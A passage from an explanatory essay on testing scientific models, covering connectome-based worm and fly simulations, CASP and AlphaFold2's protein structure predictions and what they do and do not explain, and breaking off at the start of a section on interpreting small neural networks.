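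The design document sets stricter targets. The simulated worm's speed and the frequency, length and height of its body waves should be within 15% of a real worm's, and correlations between its neurons should resemble Randi and colleagues' recordings. These are goals rather than results, and the document marks the scripts for comparing movement as "to be created" if they do not yet exist. Haspel and colleagues call OpenWorm a huge step in the right direction, but conclude that "Data was the limiting factor all along".

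Zhao and colleagues (2024) built BAAIWorm, a model in which the worm's brain and body affect each other. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, food around the simulated worm affects its sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes how much food the worm senses. The worm zigzags towards the food. The Center says the model includes all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136, the same number reported in a later study that reused the network.

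Zhao and colleagues checked the model at three levels. They compared five individual model neurons with electrode recordings. They then compared the correlations between pairs of neurons with recordings from real worms and got a mean squared error of 0.076, which is a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Finally, they compared the simulated worm's path with the way real worms approach food.

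The correlations mostly measure how well the fitting worked, because the team had adjusted the model's connections to reproduce recorded activity. They did not require each synapse to excite or inhibit its target as its chemistry would suggest. The team also found that removing synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' fibres from the model impaired forward movement. This is the right kind of experiment, but it would count towards Haspel and colleagues' criterion only if the same change had the same effect in living worms.

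### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues built a simulated animal with a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's body to show that realistic movement proves little.

1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons. The number of synapses determined the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They did not train any of these values.
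2. For the body, they used an existing physics model of a fly. It has 148 sensors, which report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing, and 42 actuators, which turn the leg joints.
3. They connected the 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so that each neuron received an arbitrary mixture of signals. Neurons that detect smells in a real worm received leg angles like all the others.
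4. They trained an artificial neural network, called the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators. The training program scored each attempt by how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies, and adjusted the decoder to raise the score.

The sphinx walks realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like a real fly's, but Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking on six legs.

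All the learning took place in the decoder. The worm's network only had to supply it with a rich enough mixture of signals that depended on the legs' recent movements. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, and engineers use random networks this way in a technique called reservoir computing. The preprint does not report trying one on the fly's body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley is quoted as saying that testing a random network is an important control for anyone building such a model. If random wiring produces the same behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence that the real wiring matters.

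Recordings from the sphinx's neurons could also mislead a researcher. The neurons' activity rises and falls with the fly's steps, even in PLM, which detects touch on a real worm's tail. A researcher who did not know how the model was built might decide that PLM helps to control walking, but its activity follows the steps only because the network receives signals from the legs throughout each one. Jonas and Kording's transistors followed the brightness of the screen for a similarly uninteresting reason.

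*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (September 2026) used BAAIWorm's network in much the same way to control a robot that handles objects. One trained network turns camera images into currents for the 15 sensory neurons, and another turns the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into the robot's movements. The connections between the worm's neurons stay fixed. Some visual information also reaches the second trained network without passing through the worm's neurons. This is engineering, and nobody would take it as evidence about worms, even though it uses the same network that makes the worm in Zhao and colleagues' simulation zigzag towards food.

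### The "uploaded" fly

Brunton posted the sphinx preprint in response to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that had claimed two weeks earlier to have "uploaded" a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons. In Eon's video, a simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off dust, and eats.

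Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs, and reserve "emulation" for one that does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

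Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account than the announcement. The company joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain towards its body. Eon used a handful of them as controls, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and compared them to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. It also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but called this "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

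The fly's realistic walk is therefore no evidence for the brain model. The brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, and in this respect Eon's fly is better than the sphinx. Eon connected taste to the fly's real taste neurons, and started grooming with neurons that trigger it in real flies. But since the team picked neurons with known effects, it is not very surprising that dust led to grooming. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

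There is better evidence for the brain model on its own, which Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. According to Asterisk, when Shiu activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, it predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, as happens in real flies. All the model's neurons have the same properties. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the strength of each connection comes from the wiring diagram, multiplied by a single constant that the researchers tuned by trial and error. One adjustable number gave them little room to build in the right answer, far less than a trained decoder would.

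The release of a new map of the fly's nervous system inspired people to post videos of fly brains playing video games, but Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behaviour, so in Mineault's words "the connectome is beside the point".

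### Twenty million circuits

Even if the right brain were connected to the right body, there would still be a problem, because very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder measured how common this is. They studied the rhythm that squeezes food onwards in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, using a simplified circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each neuron, with different ion channels, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

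About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in roughly the right pattern. About 450,000, or 2%, also fell within the range of recordings from real animals on every measure the researchers used, such as the length of each cycle. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms despite very different synapses and ion channels.

The rhythm does rule out 98% of the circuits. But a researcher who found one of the 450,000 that produce it would have little reason to think it was the one in the animal, and recording the same rhythm for longer would hardly help. There may not even be a single correct circuit, since Prinz, Bucher and Marder suggested that individual animals might differ considerably in these properties and still produce a normal rhythm.

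Haspel and colleagues cite this work to explain why nobody could have filled the gaps in OpenWorm by watching worms move. They consider it "essentially impossible" to work out how neurons affect each other from behaviour, or even from the neurons' ongoing activity. Perturbations provide more information, because two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently when someone silences a synapse. Haspel and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct a simple simulated network of 100 neurons from its activity. Longer recordings reduced the errors somewhat, but stimulating the neurons during the recording reduced them far more.

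### Predicting recordings that played no part in the fitting

Checking a model's individual neurons gives many more chances to find errors than checking its behaviour, but it matters which recordings the modellers have already used. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and others, who trained artificial neural networks on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. This is a fair test of prediction but weak evidence about mechanism, because the networks do not represent the worm's biophysics and the second half of a recording has a lot in common with the first.

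Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, followed the anatomy more closely. They modelled 15 neurons involved in switching between forward and backward movement, allowed only connections that appear in the connectome, and estimated their strengths from recordings. The model switches direction much as a worm does, but they fed it the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. They also set its speed to match the real neurons' switching rate, so that rate is not a test of the model. Its match to finer statistical patterns in the recordings is better evidence, because they did not tune the model to those patterns directly.

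The strongest evidence so far comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled tens of thousands of neurons, of 64 types, that help the fly see motion. (Turaga, the critic of Eon's fly, was on the team (Michigan Public, 2024).) They used the connectome to set which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. They did not know how strongly each kind of synapse acts or how quickly each type of neuron responds, so they trained these values, without using any recordings of neurons, until the model could tell how things were moving in video clips.

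They then compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies, and the two largely agreed. For example, T4 and T5 neurons in real flies respond to movement in particular directions, and so did those in the model.

Brunton and colleagues also trained part of their model on a task, but they compared it with real flies on what they had trained it to do, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues compared theirs on something they had not trained it to do. Their training rewarded correct answers about motion, and nothing in it required the neurons labelled T4 to behave like a fly's T4 neurons. If the wiring had been irrelevant, any of the 64 types might have ended up detecting direction. Agreement across many types is hard to explain unless the wiring and the task together do much to determine what each neuron does. Labels in the sphinx carry no such information, and PLM could swap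 places with a smell neuron without any noticeable effect.

The problem of many solutions remained. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, and these made different predictions for some of the neurons. The versions that were better at the task also tended to match the recordings better, so the team could use task performance to choose between them without looking at the recordings.

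This method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Physiologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but much less was known about what most of the worm's nerve ring does. The fly's visual system also has unusually regular wiring that repeats across the eye. Eon's fly includes this model of vision, but vision barely affects its behaviour, so the good evidence for the model does little to support the rest of the simulation.

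A harder test of a worm simulation, proposed in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, is to stimulate a neuron or remove an ion channel in the model, do the same to a living worm, and compare the results. Randi and colleagues' atlas already contains thousands of suitable measurements. For example, one could activate the neuron RID in the simulation and see whether the neurons URX, ADL and AWB respond. They do in real worms, where neuropeptides appear to carry the signal. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, so existing simulations would probably fail this test even if they crawled realistically.

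## Protein folding: a contest that declared a problem solved

Biologists who simulate worms are still proposing standards for judging one another's models, but researchers who predict the shapes of proteins agreed on theirs in 1994, when they began a regular contest with hidden answers and outside judges. In 2020, the contest's organisers announced that AlphaFold2, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, had solved the problem. AlphaFold2's scores have held up well. The argument since then has been about which problem it solved and whether it has learned anything about why proteins fold.

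### Three questions with one name

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are linked. There are 20 common kinds, and their order is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. In 1961, Christian Anfinsen's laboratory let an unfolded protein refold and showed that the sequence encodes the structure. People have since used "the protein folding problem" for at least three questions:

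- Which forces fix the structure? Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the state with the lowest free energy, a quantity that balances the attractions within the chain against the freedom of movement it loses by folding. A full answer would say how all the pushes and pulls between atoms add up to one shape rather than another.
- How does the chain get there? Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1968 that a chain could take up an enormous number of shapes. If a protein of 100 residues tried them at random, it would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one, yet most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.
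- How can someone predict the structure from the sequence? This is a practical question, and predictors may use any information that helps, including the known structures of related proteins.

Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, divide the problem in much the same way, and stress that a good predictor does not automatically explain the forces or the path. They compare such a predictor to a powerful new experimental technique for finding structures. A complete theory of the forces would answer all three questions, because a computer could simulate the chain until it settled. But such simulations have folded only small proteins from scratch, with roughly 10 to 80 residues.

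Biologists knew long before AlphaFold that having a protein's structure is different from understanding it. Richard Feynman rejected the description test in his physics lectures of the early 1960s. He called it a triumph that researchers had found the exact position of every atom in certain proteins, but complained that "we do not understand why it works the way it does".

### Why the answers had to be hidden

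In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did much worse when other people used them. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that some of the successes may have been "postdictions", in which the predictors already knew the structure. Someone who knows the structure can keep adjusting a method until it gives that structure, and may sincerely believe that the method found it, so postdiction need not involve fraud.

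In 1994, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to prevent this. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just determined but not made public, or will soon determine. Research groups typically have three weeks from receiving a sequence to return their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. This assessment is also blind, because the assessors see only a number for each group.

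The organisers wrote of the first round that "plenty went wrong with these predictions", and they considered this the main value of the exercise. The only reliable guide to a protein's structure was the known structure of a related protein. Some predictors used physics to refine their models, adjusting the atoms to lower the calculated energy, but this seemed to make the models worse. After the second round, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", and the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

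Most of the progress over the next few rounds came from using evolutionary relationships between proteins rather than physics. Related proteins keep much the same shape even when their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect, so better ways of finding distant relatives gave better models. Physics-based methods did impressively on some small proteins but failed on larger ones. From about 2002 to 2016, overall accuracy hardly improved.

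A second kind of evolutionary evidence ended the standstill. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may make the protein work badly until another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Across a family of related proteins, two positions that tend to change together are therefore probably in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain. For years, researchers looked for such pairs one at a time and could not separate touching pairs from those that varied together for other reasons. From around 2010, they separated them much better by analysing all the pairs at once. Neural networks later used these patterns to estimate the distance between each pair.

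### How CASP scores a model

The contest's main measure since its third round is the GDT-TS, short for global distance test total score. A program lays the model over the experimental structure as closely as it can, and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each residue lies from its correct position. It works out the percentage of residues that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.)

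For example, a model of a ten-residue protein might have errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0, 3.5, 6.0 and 12.0 ångströms.

| Distance allowed | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 4 | 40 |
| 2 ångströms | 6 | 60 |
| 4 ångströms | 8 | 80 |
| 8 ångströms | 9 | 90 |

The average gives a score of 67.5, which would be the same if the worst residue were 30 ångströms out instead of 12. Root-mean-square deviation, the older measure, would more than double, from 4.6 to 9.8 ångströms, because it squares the errors before averaging them. GDT-TS therefore gives credit to a model that is mostly right but has one loose end of the chain in the wrong place.

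According to Lupas and colleagues, a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is correct, and 70 means it is also accurate locally. They put experimental structures at about 95. The CASP organisers set the threshold at 90, because experiments have errors too and a perfect score is very unlikely. The score depends only on the final positions of the atoms, so a program could get 100 without representing any forces or any folding path.

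### How AlphaFold2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that takes a protein's sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that matching positions fall in the same column. The network keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each position, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions.

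The tables pass through 48 Evoformer blocks, each of which uses information from each table to update the other. Many of the updates to the pair table involve three residues at a time. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. Distances that break this rule, the triangle inequality, can't describe a real object, so DeepMind designed the updates to help the network keep its distances consistent.

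A final part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into positions in space. It starts with all the residues at a single point and moves and rotates each one separately. It often breaks the chain along the way, because this makes it easier to correct every part at once. The network then takes its output as input and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

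DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then had about 175,000 entries. The team also trained it on some of its own confident predictions for other sequences. The designers built in some knowledge of physics and geometry, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. They tidied the finished structures with a conventional model of the forces between atoms, but this did not make them more accurate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the result as an implicit mapping from sequences to structures, learned without a compact theory of folding.

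### The 2020 contest

An earlier version of AlphaFold had won in 2018, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. In 2020, at CASP14, AlphaFold2 achieved a median GDT-TS of 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), reports that another group scored higher than AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

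The assessors knew the program only as group 427, and its results looked suspicious. At an online meeting that August, the assessor Nick Grishin said that either the group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and his colleagues, fellow assessors, suggested a way to find out. For almost a decade, they had been trying to determine the structure of a receptor from the membrane of a microbe. They had good X-ray data, but X-ray detectors record only the brightness of each scattered beam. To calculate a structure, crystallographers also need each beam's phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. They can estimate the phases from a fairly accurate model of the protein, if they already have one.

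The receptor became target T1100. AlphaFold2's models were good enough for Lupas and colleagues to solve the structure readily. Its model scored about 80 on GDT-TS, and the next best groups scored about 55. Those groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help much in solving the structure.

T1100 is more convincing than an ordinary CASP target because nobody had yet determined its structure, so it couldn't have been leaked. The prediction not only scored well but also let the experimenters interpret their data after years of failing to do so.

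For about two-thirds of the targets in CASP14, the best model scored above 90, which the organisers counted as competitive with experiment. Some of the remaining disagreements may have come from the experimental structures, which CASP uses as its ground truth, rather than from the program. In seven targets where models differed from experiment in a small region, an assessor found that 64 of the 105 residues involved were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The crystal had probably pushed them out of their natural positions. For another protein, the best computed structures were accurate enough to expose errors in the laboratory's own structure, because they fitted its raw measurements better.

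### Who said "solved", and of what

Moult concluded at the end of the CASP14 conference that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. In print, he and his fellow organisers called the results "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins". They used "classical" to mean the problem of calculating a structure from a sequence. DeepMind headed its announcement "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", but Jumper and colleagues were more careful in their paper, describing their subject as only the structure prediction "component" of the folding problem.

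Lupas and colleagues think AlphaFold2 can deduce the structure of most proteins from their sequences, provided that the protein folds and the program has access to the databases. They consider two objections to calling this a solution, that a solution should bring understanding and that the program doesn't work from a single sequence alone, and write that these "boil down to semantics". But they deny that the whole folding problem is solved, because a sequence also determines the path by which the protein folds, how it changes shape in different conditions, and what it binds to, none of which AlphaFold2 addressed.

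The complaint about single sequences concerns a practical limitation. A protein in a cell folds without using the sequences of related proteins, but AlphaFold usually needs them to predict its structure. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) reports an average TM-score of 0.408 for 133 proteins when AlphaFold was given only each protein's own sequence. The TM-score is another measure of similarity, running from 0 to 1, and two structures with the same overall fold generally score above 0.5. So without evolutionary information, the program usually failed to get even the general shape. Bouatta and colleagues also expected it to have trouble with designed proteins, which may have few relatives, and to miss changes in structure caused by a single mutation.

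A contest cannot settle the general dispute between prediction and explanation, which is about whether a solution must bring understanding. But CASP14 provided some evidence of how accurate prediction can be without explanation. In 2008, the organisers had added a category for refining rough models because they assumed that only a representation of the physical forces could bring the models to atomic accuracy. In 2021, they concluded that this assumption looked wrong. None of the refinement methods came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold2 reached directly. Experts had expected to need at least some understanding of the forces before they could predict structures this well, but DeepMind succeeded without it.

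### Do predictors retrace the folding path?

Most structure predictors work in steps, so researchers can compare the intermediate structures with the way a real protein folds. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, made this comparison for eight programs and 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had studied in the laboratory. They modified seven of the programs to save their intermediate structures and ran most of these 200 times on each protein. DeepMind supplied one AlphaFold2 run for each protein.

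They first tested whether the programs could be used to predict which proteins fold in a single step and which pause at an intermediate stage. They measured the chance that a program would rank a randomly chosen one-step protein as more likely to fold in one step than a randomly chosen protein from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. The seven modified programs scored between about 0.56 and 0.67, so their steps contained some information about folding, but a rule that used only the length of the chain scored 0.74. The researchers had only one AlphaFold2 run per protein, so they could not calculate this measure for it. AlphaFold2 classified 61% of the proteins correctly, about the same as the best of the other programs, compared with 66% for the chain-length rule.

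Next they took 79 proteins that fold in one step and tested whether the programs' steps could predict how fast each one folds. Again, none predicted this as well as chain length did. For several programs the relationship was backwards, and proteins that folded later in the simulation tended to fold faster in reality.

Outeiral and colleagues also compared the programs' intermediate structures with experimental data for 11 proteins. In these experiments, researchers put a partly folded protein in heavy water, where exposed hydrogen atoms swap with heavier ones and buried atoms mostly do not. This shows which parts have already folded. Only one program, EVfold, predicted the contacts within the intermediates better than chance. Many of the predicted intermediates were also physically impossible because their atoms overlapped. Even for the best programs, including AlphaFold2, 30–40% of the intermediates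 had this problem.

These results are good evidence that the programs' steps are not folding paths. This is unsurprising for AlphaFold2, whose structure module starts with every residue in the same place and lets the chain come apart. The study's title goes further than the results, because a program could have learned a lot about the forces that hold a finished protein together without reproducing the path by which it folded. Similarly, someone can work out that a marble will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl without being able to say how it will roll. Outeiral and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are an imperfect standard, since the same protein can fold differently at another temperature or acidity, and laboratories have disagreed about some of the proteins.

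### An energy function or a good memory

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested how well AlphaFold can judge finished structures. They suspected that it had learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a structure suits a sequence, and that it needed the related sequences only to find roughly the right shape among a vast number of possible ones.

Roney and Ovchinnikov separated scoring from searching by giving AlphaFold candidate structures to score. AlphaFold can accept the structure of a related protein as a hint. They gave it a sequence without any related sequences and used a decoy as the hint. A decoy is a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They removed the decoy's amino acid identities so that AlphaFold could not rely on a match between the two sequences. Then they combined AlphaFold's confidence in its answer with a measure of how closely the answer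 resembled the decoy, and checked whether this score was higher for more accurate decoys.

The test used 133 proteins, with thousands of decoys for each. AlphaFold's average score was 0.925, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship to the correct one. Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function based on physics and statistics, scored 0.760, and DeepAccNet, a neural network built for judging models, scored 0.831. AlphaFold also beat every method entered in the model-judging part of CASP14, which used a fresh set of proteins. So it could recognise good structures for proteins whose structures it could not find by itself.

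Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that has its best value near the real structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is. They say they don't mean a literal physical free energy. A network could have learned such a function from the statistics of known proteins, such as the tendency of oily residues to be packed inside. This would be real knowledge about which structures suit which sequences, but it might fail wherever the archive of known structures reflects the physics poorly.

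Fold-switching proteins are a good place to look for such failures. Each has two stable structures for the same sequence, and often changes between them when it binds to something. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, argue that if AlphaFold had learned the energetics of proteins, it should find both. They tested several versions on 92 such proteins and generated more than 280,000 predicted structures. Together, the versions found both folds for only 32 proteins, or 35%, although most of the proteins' known structures, and perhaps all of them, had been in the training data. AlphaFold3, a newer version released in 2024, found both for just seven, even though the researchers included the proteins' binding partners in its input where they could.

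AlphaFold's confidence was also misleading. With the most successful method, about 30% of all models matched neither of a protein's two real folds, but among the models AlphaFold ranked highest, nearly 70% did not match either. AlphaFold ranked the more stable of the two real folds higher only half the time, no better than chance.

Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven fold-switching proteins that were not in the training data, and AlphaFold found the second fold for one. This looks like memorisation, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were still 35%, AlphaFold would succeed on one or none of the seven almost a quarter of the time. On the other hand, the researchers generated about 280,000 more models for these seven alone, giving AlphaFold over ten times as many attempts per protein as before.

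Retraining the network is a more direct test. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used CFold, which has AlphaFold2's design but was trained on fewer structures. If AlphaFold2 had predicted the second folds from general principles, CFold might be expected to predict them too. They tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins and concluded that AlphaFold2's successes came from its training set. The study was published in 2025 under the more cautious title *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*.

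The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold could tell a protein's known structure from imperfect versions of it, whereas Chakravarty and colleagues tested whether it could find two real structures and judge which was more stable. A function that measures how much a structure resembles those in the archive could do the first task very well and fail at the second. AlphaFold therefore seems to have learned to recognise a plausible structure for a given sequence, which is more than looking up answers. But the evidence does not show that it can calculate the energies that determine which of two plausible structures is more stable. Newer programs have not changed this much. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, says that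 deep learning models still tend to predict a single structure and often struggle with the alternatives.

### Looking inside the network

Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, studied what OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold2, computes on the way to an answer. Using 552 proteins, they trained a simple program after each of the network's 48 blocks to read the distances between residues from the pair table. If the program succeeds, the table must already contain information about the final structure in an accessible form.

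The accuracy of the distances rose quickly until about block 18, levelled off until about block 33, and then rose again. By block 9, the distances were good enough to reconstruct the right overall fold for a typical protein. But violations of the triangle inequality, which make the distances inconsistent with one another, rose and fell twice. Khire and colleagues propose that the network alternates between gathering evidence from related sequences and correcting the geometry.

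They also disabled components of the network, including one part of the pair-table calculation, which they skipped from the first block onwards. Skipping it up to block 20 instead of block 10 lowered the TM-score by around 0.7, so this component does something essential in those blocks, though the experiment doesn't show exactly what. The researchers are also cautious about the geometry. When they randomly shuffled the errors in the distances, the violations rose and fell in a similar way, so the pattern may partly reflect changes in the size of the errors.

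This work shows more about how the network computes than about whether it has learned physics. The triangle inequality holds for any set of points, so a network can satisfy it without representing physical forces.

### A simple model of the path

Some physicists have made progress on how the chain folds by taking the final structure as given. Ooka and Arai (2023), in *Accurate prediction of protein folding mechanisms by simple structure-based statistical mechanical models*, describe each residue with a single number, m, which is 1 if the residue is in its final arrangement and 0 if it isn't. In the older model that they built on, the energy is

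H = Σ ε(i,j) mᵢ mᵢ₊₁ … mⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of residues, and ε(i,j) is the energy of the contact between residues i and j in the folded protein. The product is 1 only if i, j and every residue between them have folded, so the contact contributes energy only then. Each residue that folds also loses some freedom to move, which raises the free energy.

A small example shows why a protein might fold all at once. Suppose a chain has four residues. Folding each residue raises the chain's free energy by 1 unit, and each of three contacts, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4, lowers it by 3 units. If the chain folds from one end, its free energy rises from 0 to 1 and then 2, because the first two residues form no contacts. The third residue completes one contact, which brings the total back to 0, and the fourth completes the other two, which brings it to −5. Because the free energy has to rise before it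 can fall, nearly every copy of the protein will be either unfolded or completely folded at any moment.

The older model fails for many larger proteins, because their two ends may come together before the middle has folded. In apomyoglobin, for instance, helices near both ends form first. Ooka and Arai therefore added virtual links, which allow distant parts of the chain to make contact before everything between them has folded. Each link carries an entropy penalty, because joining two parts of the chain restricts its movement. The model still has an exact solution, so a computer can add up all possible states without listing them.

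The new model correctly predicted which helices form first in apomyoglobin. For lysozyme, an enzyme found in egg white, it predicted that 91% of the molecules would take a slow route and 9% a fast one. Experimenters had observed both routes and found that the slow one was more common. In the model, most molecules take the slow route because its first barrier is lower, but they meet a higher barrier later. The model also does well on a form of the intervention test. When Ooka and Arai removed all but one of the four chemical bridges that hold lysozyme together, they found that the bridges in one half of the protein were critical for the slow route, which agrees with experiments on altered proteins.

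The model includes only contacts that exist in the finished structure, so it misses dead ends in which the wrong parts of the chain stick together. For the same reason, it underestimated how much of the lysozyme would be in the main intermediate state, at about 45% instead of 60%. Most of the comparisons used experiments that other researchers had already published, so they were not blind tests like CASP. One exception is a prediction about a small protein called BPTI with its bridges already in place, which nobody had tested.

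Lupas and colleagues wondered whether predicting structures had been too hard for the human mind. Bouatta and colleagues describe a similarly pessimistic view, in which each fold results from so many interactions that no general principle could explain it. Ooka and Arai's success suggests that this view is too pessimistic about the folding path, much of which a person can understand by assuming that only the contacts in the final structure matter. But their model needs that structure as input, so it cannot explain why the protein has it. AlphaFold can supply the structure but doesn't explain it either.

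### The contest after AlphaFold2

CASP continued, and its organisers have moved on to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the 2024 round, CASP16, says that early rounds tested whether the methods were useful at all, while recent ones mostly test how close researchers are to not needing experiments. For single proteins, accuracy had barely changed since 2022, probably because the experiments were not precise enough to reveal further improvement. AlphaFold3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold2. Grishin, who had suspected cheating four years earlier, was one of the assessors for single proteins. Their paper, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues), reported that predictors had missed no target's fold and called the prediction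 of single-domain folds "nearly solved".

The results were much worse where there was less data to learn from. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, nearly all the models were poor unless the structure of a similar molecule was available, and deep learning was no better than older methods. The organisers think the main reason is that the archive contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins. Antibodies bound to their targets were also difficult to predict, probably because the two have not evolved together and so have no matching mutations to find. The most successful group on these combined AlphaFold with a traditional method based on physics, and the best RNA group also used a mixture of methods. It isn't clear how much the physics contributed, but these are the cases where one would expect it to help.

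The organisers designed CASP17, held in 2026, around such weaknesses. The contest's website describes a "performance plateau" after the previous round, and lists antibody complexes, RNA and proteins with several structures among the areas that need a breakthrough (CASP, 2026). The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side, and selects the best of their models. The report gives rankings but no scores, so it does not show whether anyone has made the breakthrough on antibodies.

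General-purpose AI agents now predict structures too, and they also depend heavily on existing data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested agents that write and run their own code. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but were much less accurate when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, a kind of judgement AlphaFold had made well with Roney and Ovchinnikov's decoys.

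## Small neural networks said to be fully explained

AlphaFold is too large for anyone to have accounted for every part of it, but researchers have said they fully explained some much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, said they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm a small network uses to add numbers. Other researchers have since found similar networks that add in a different way, and have proposed stricter standards for a full explanation. By one of these standards, a network with only 432 parameters was still unexplained in 2026.

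### Adding on a circle

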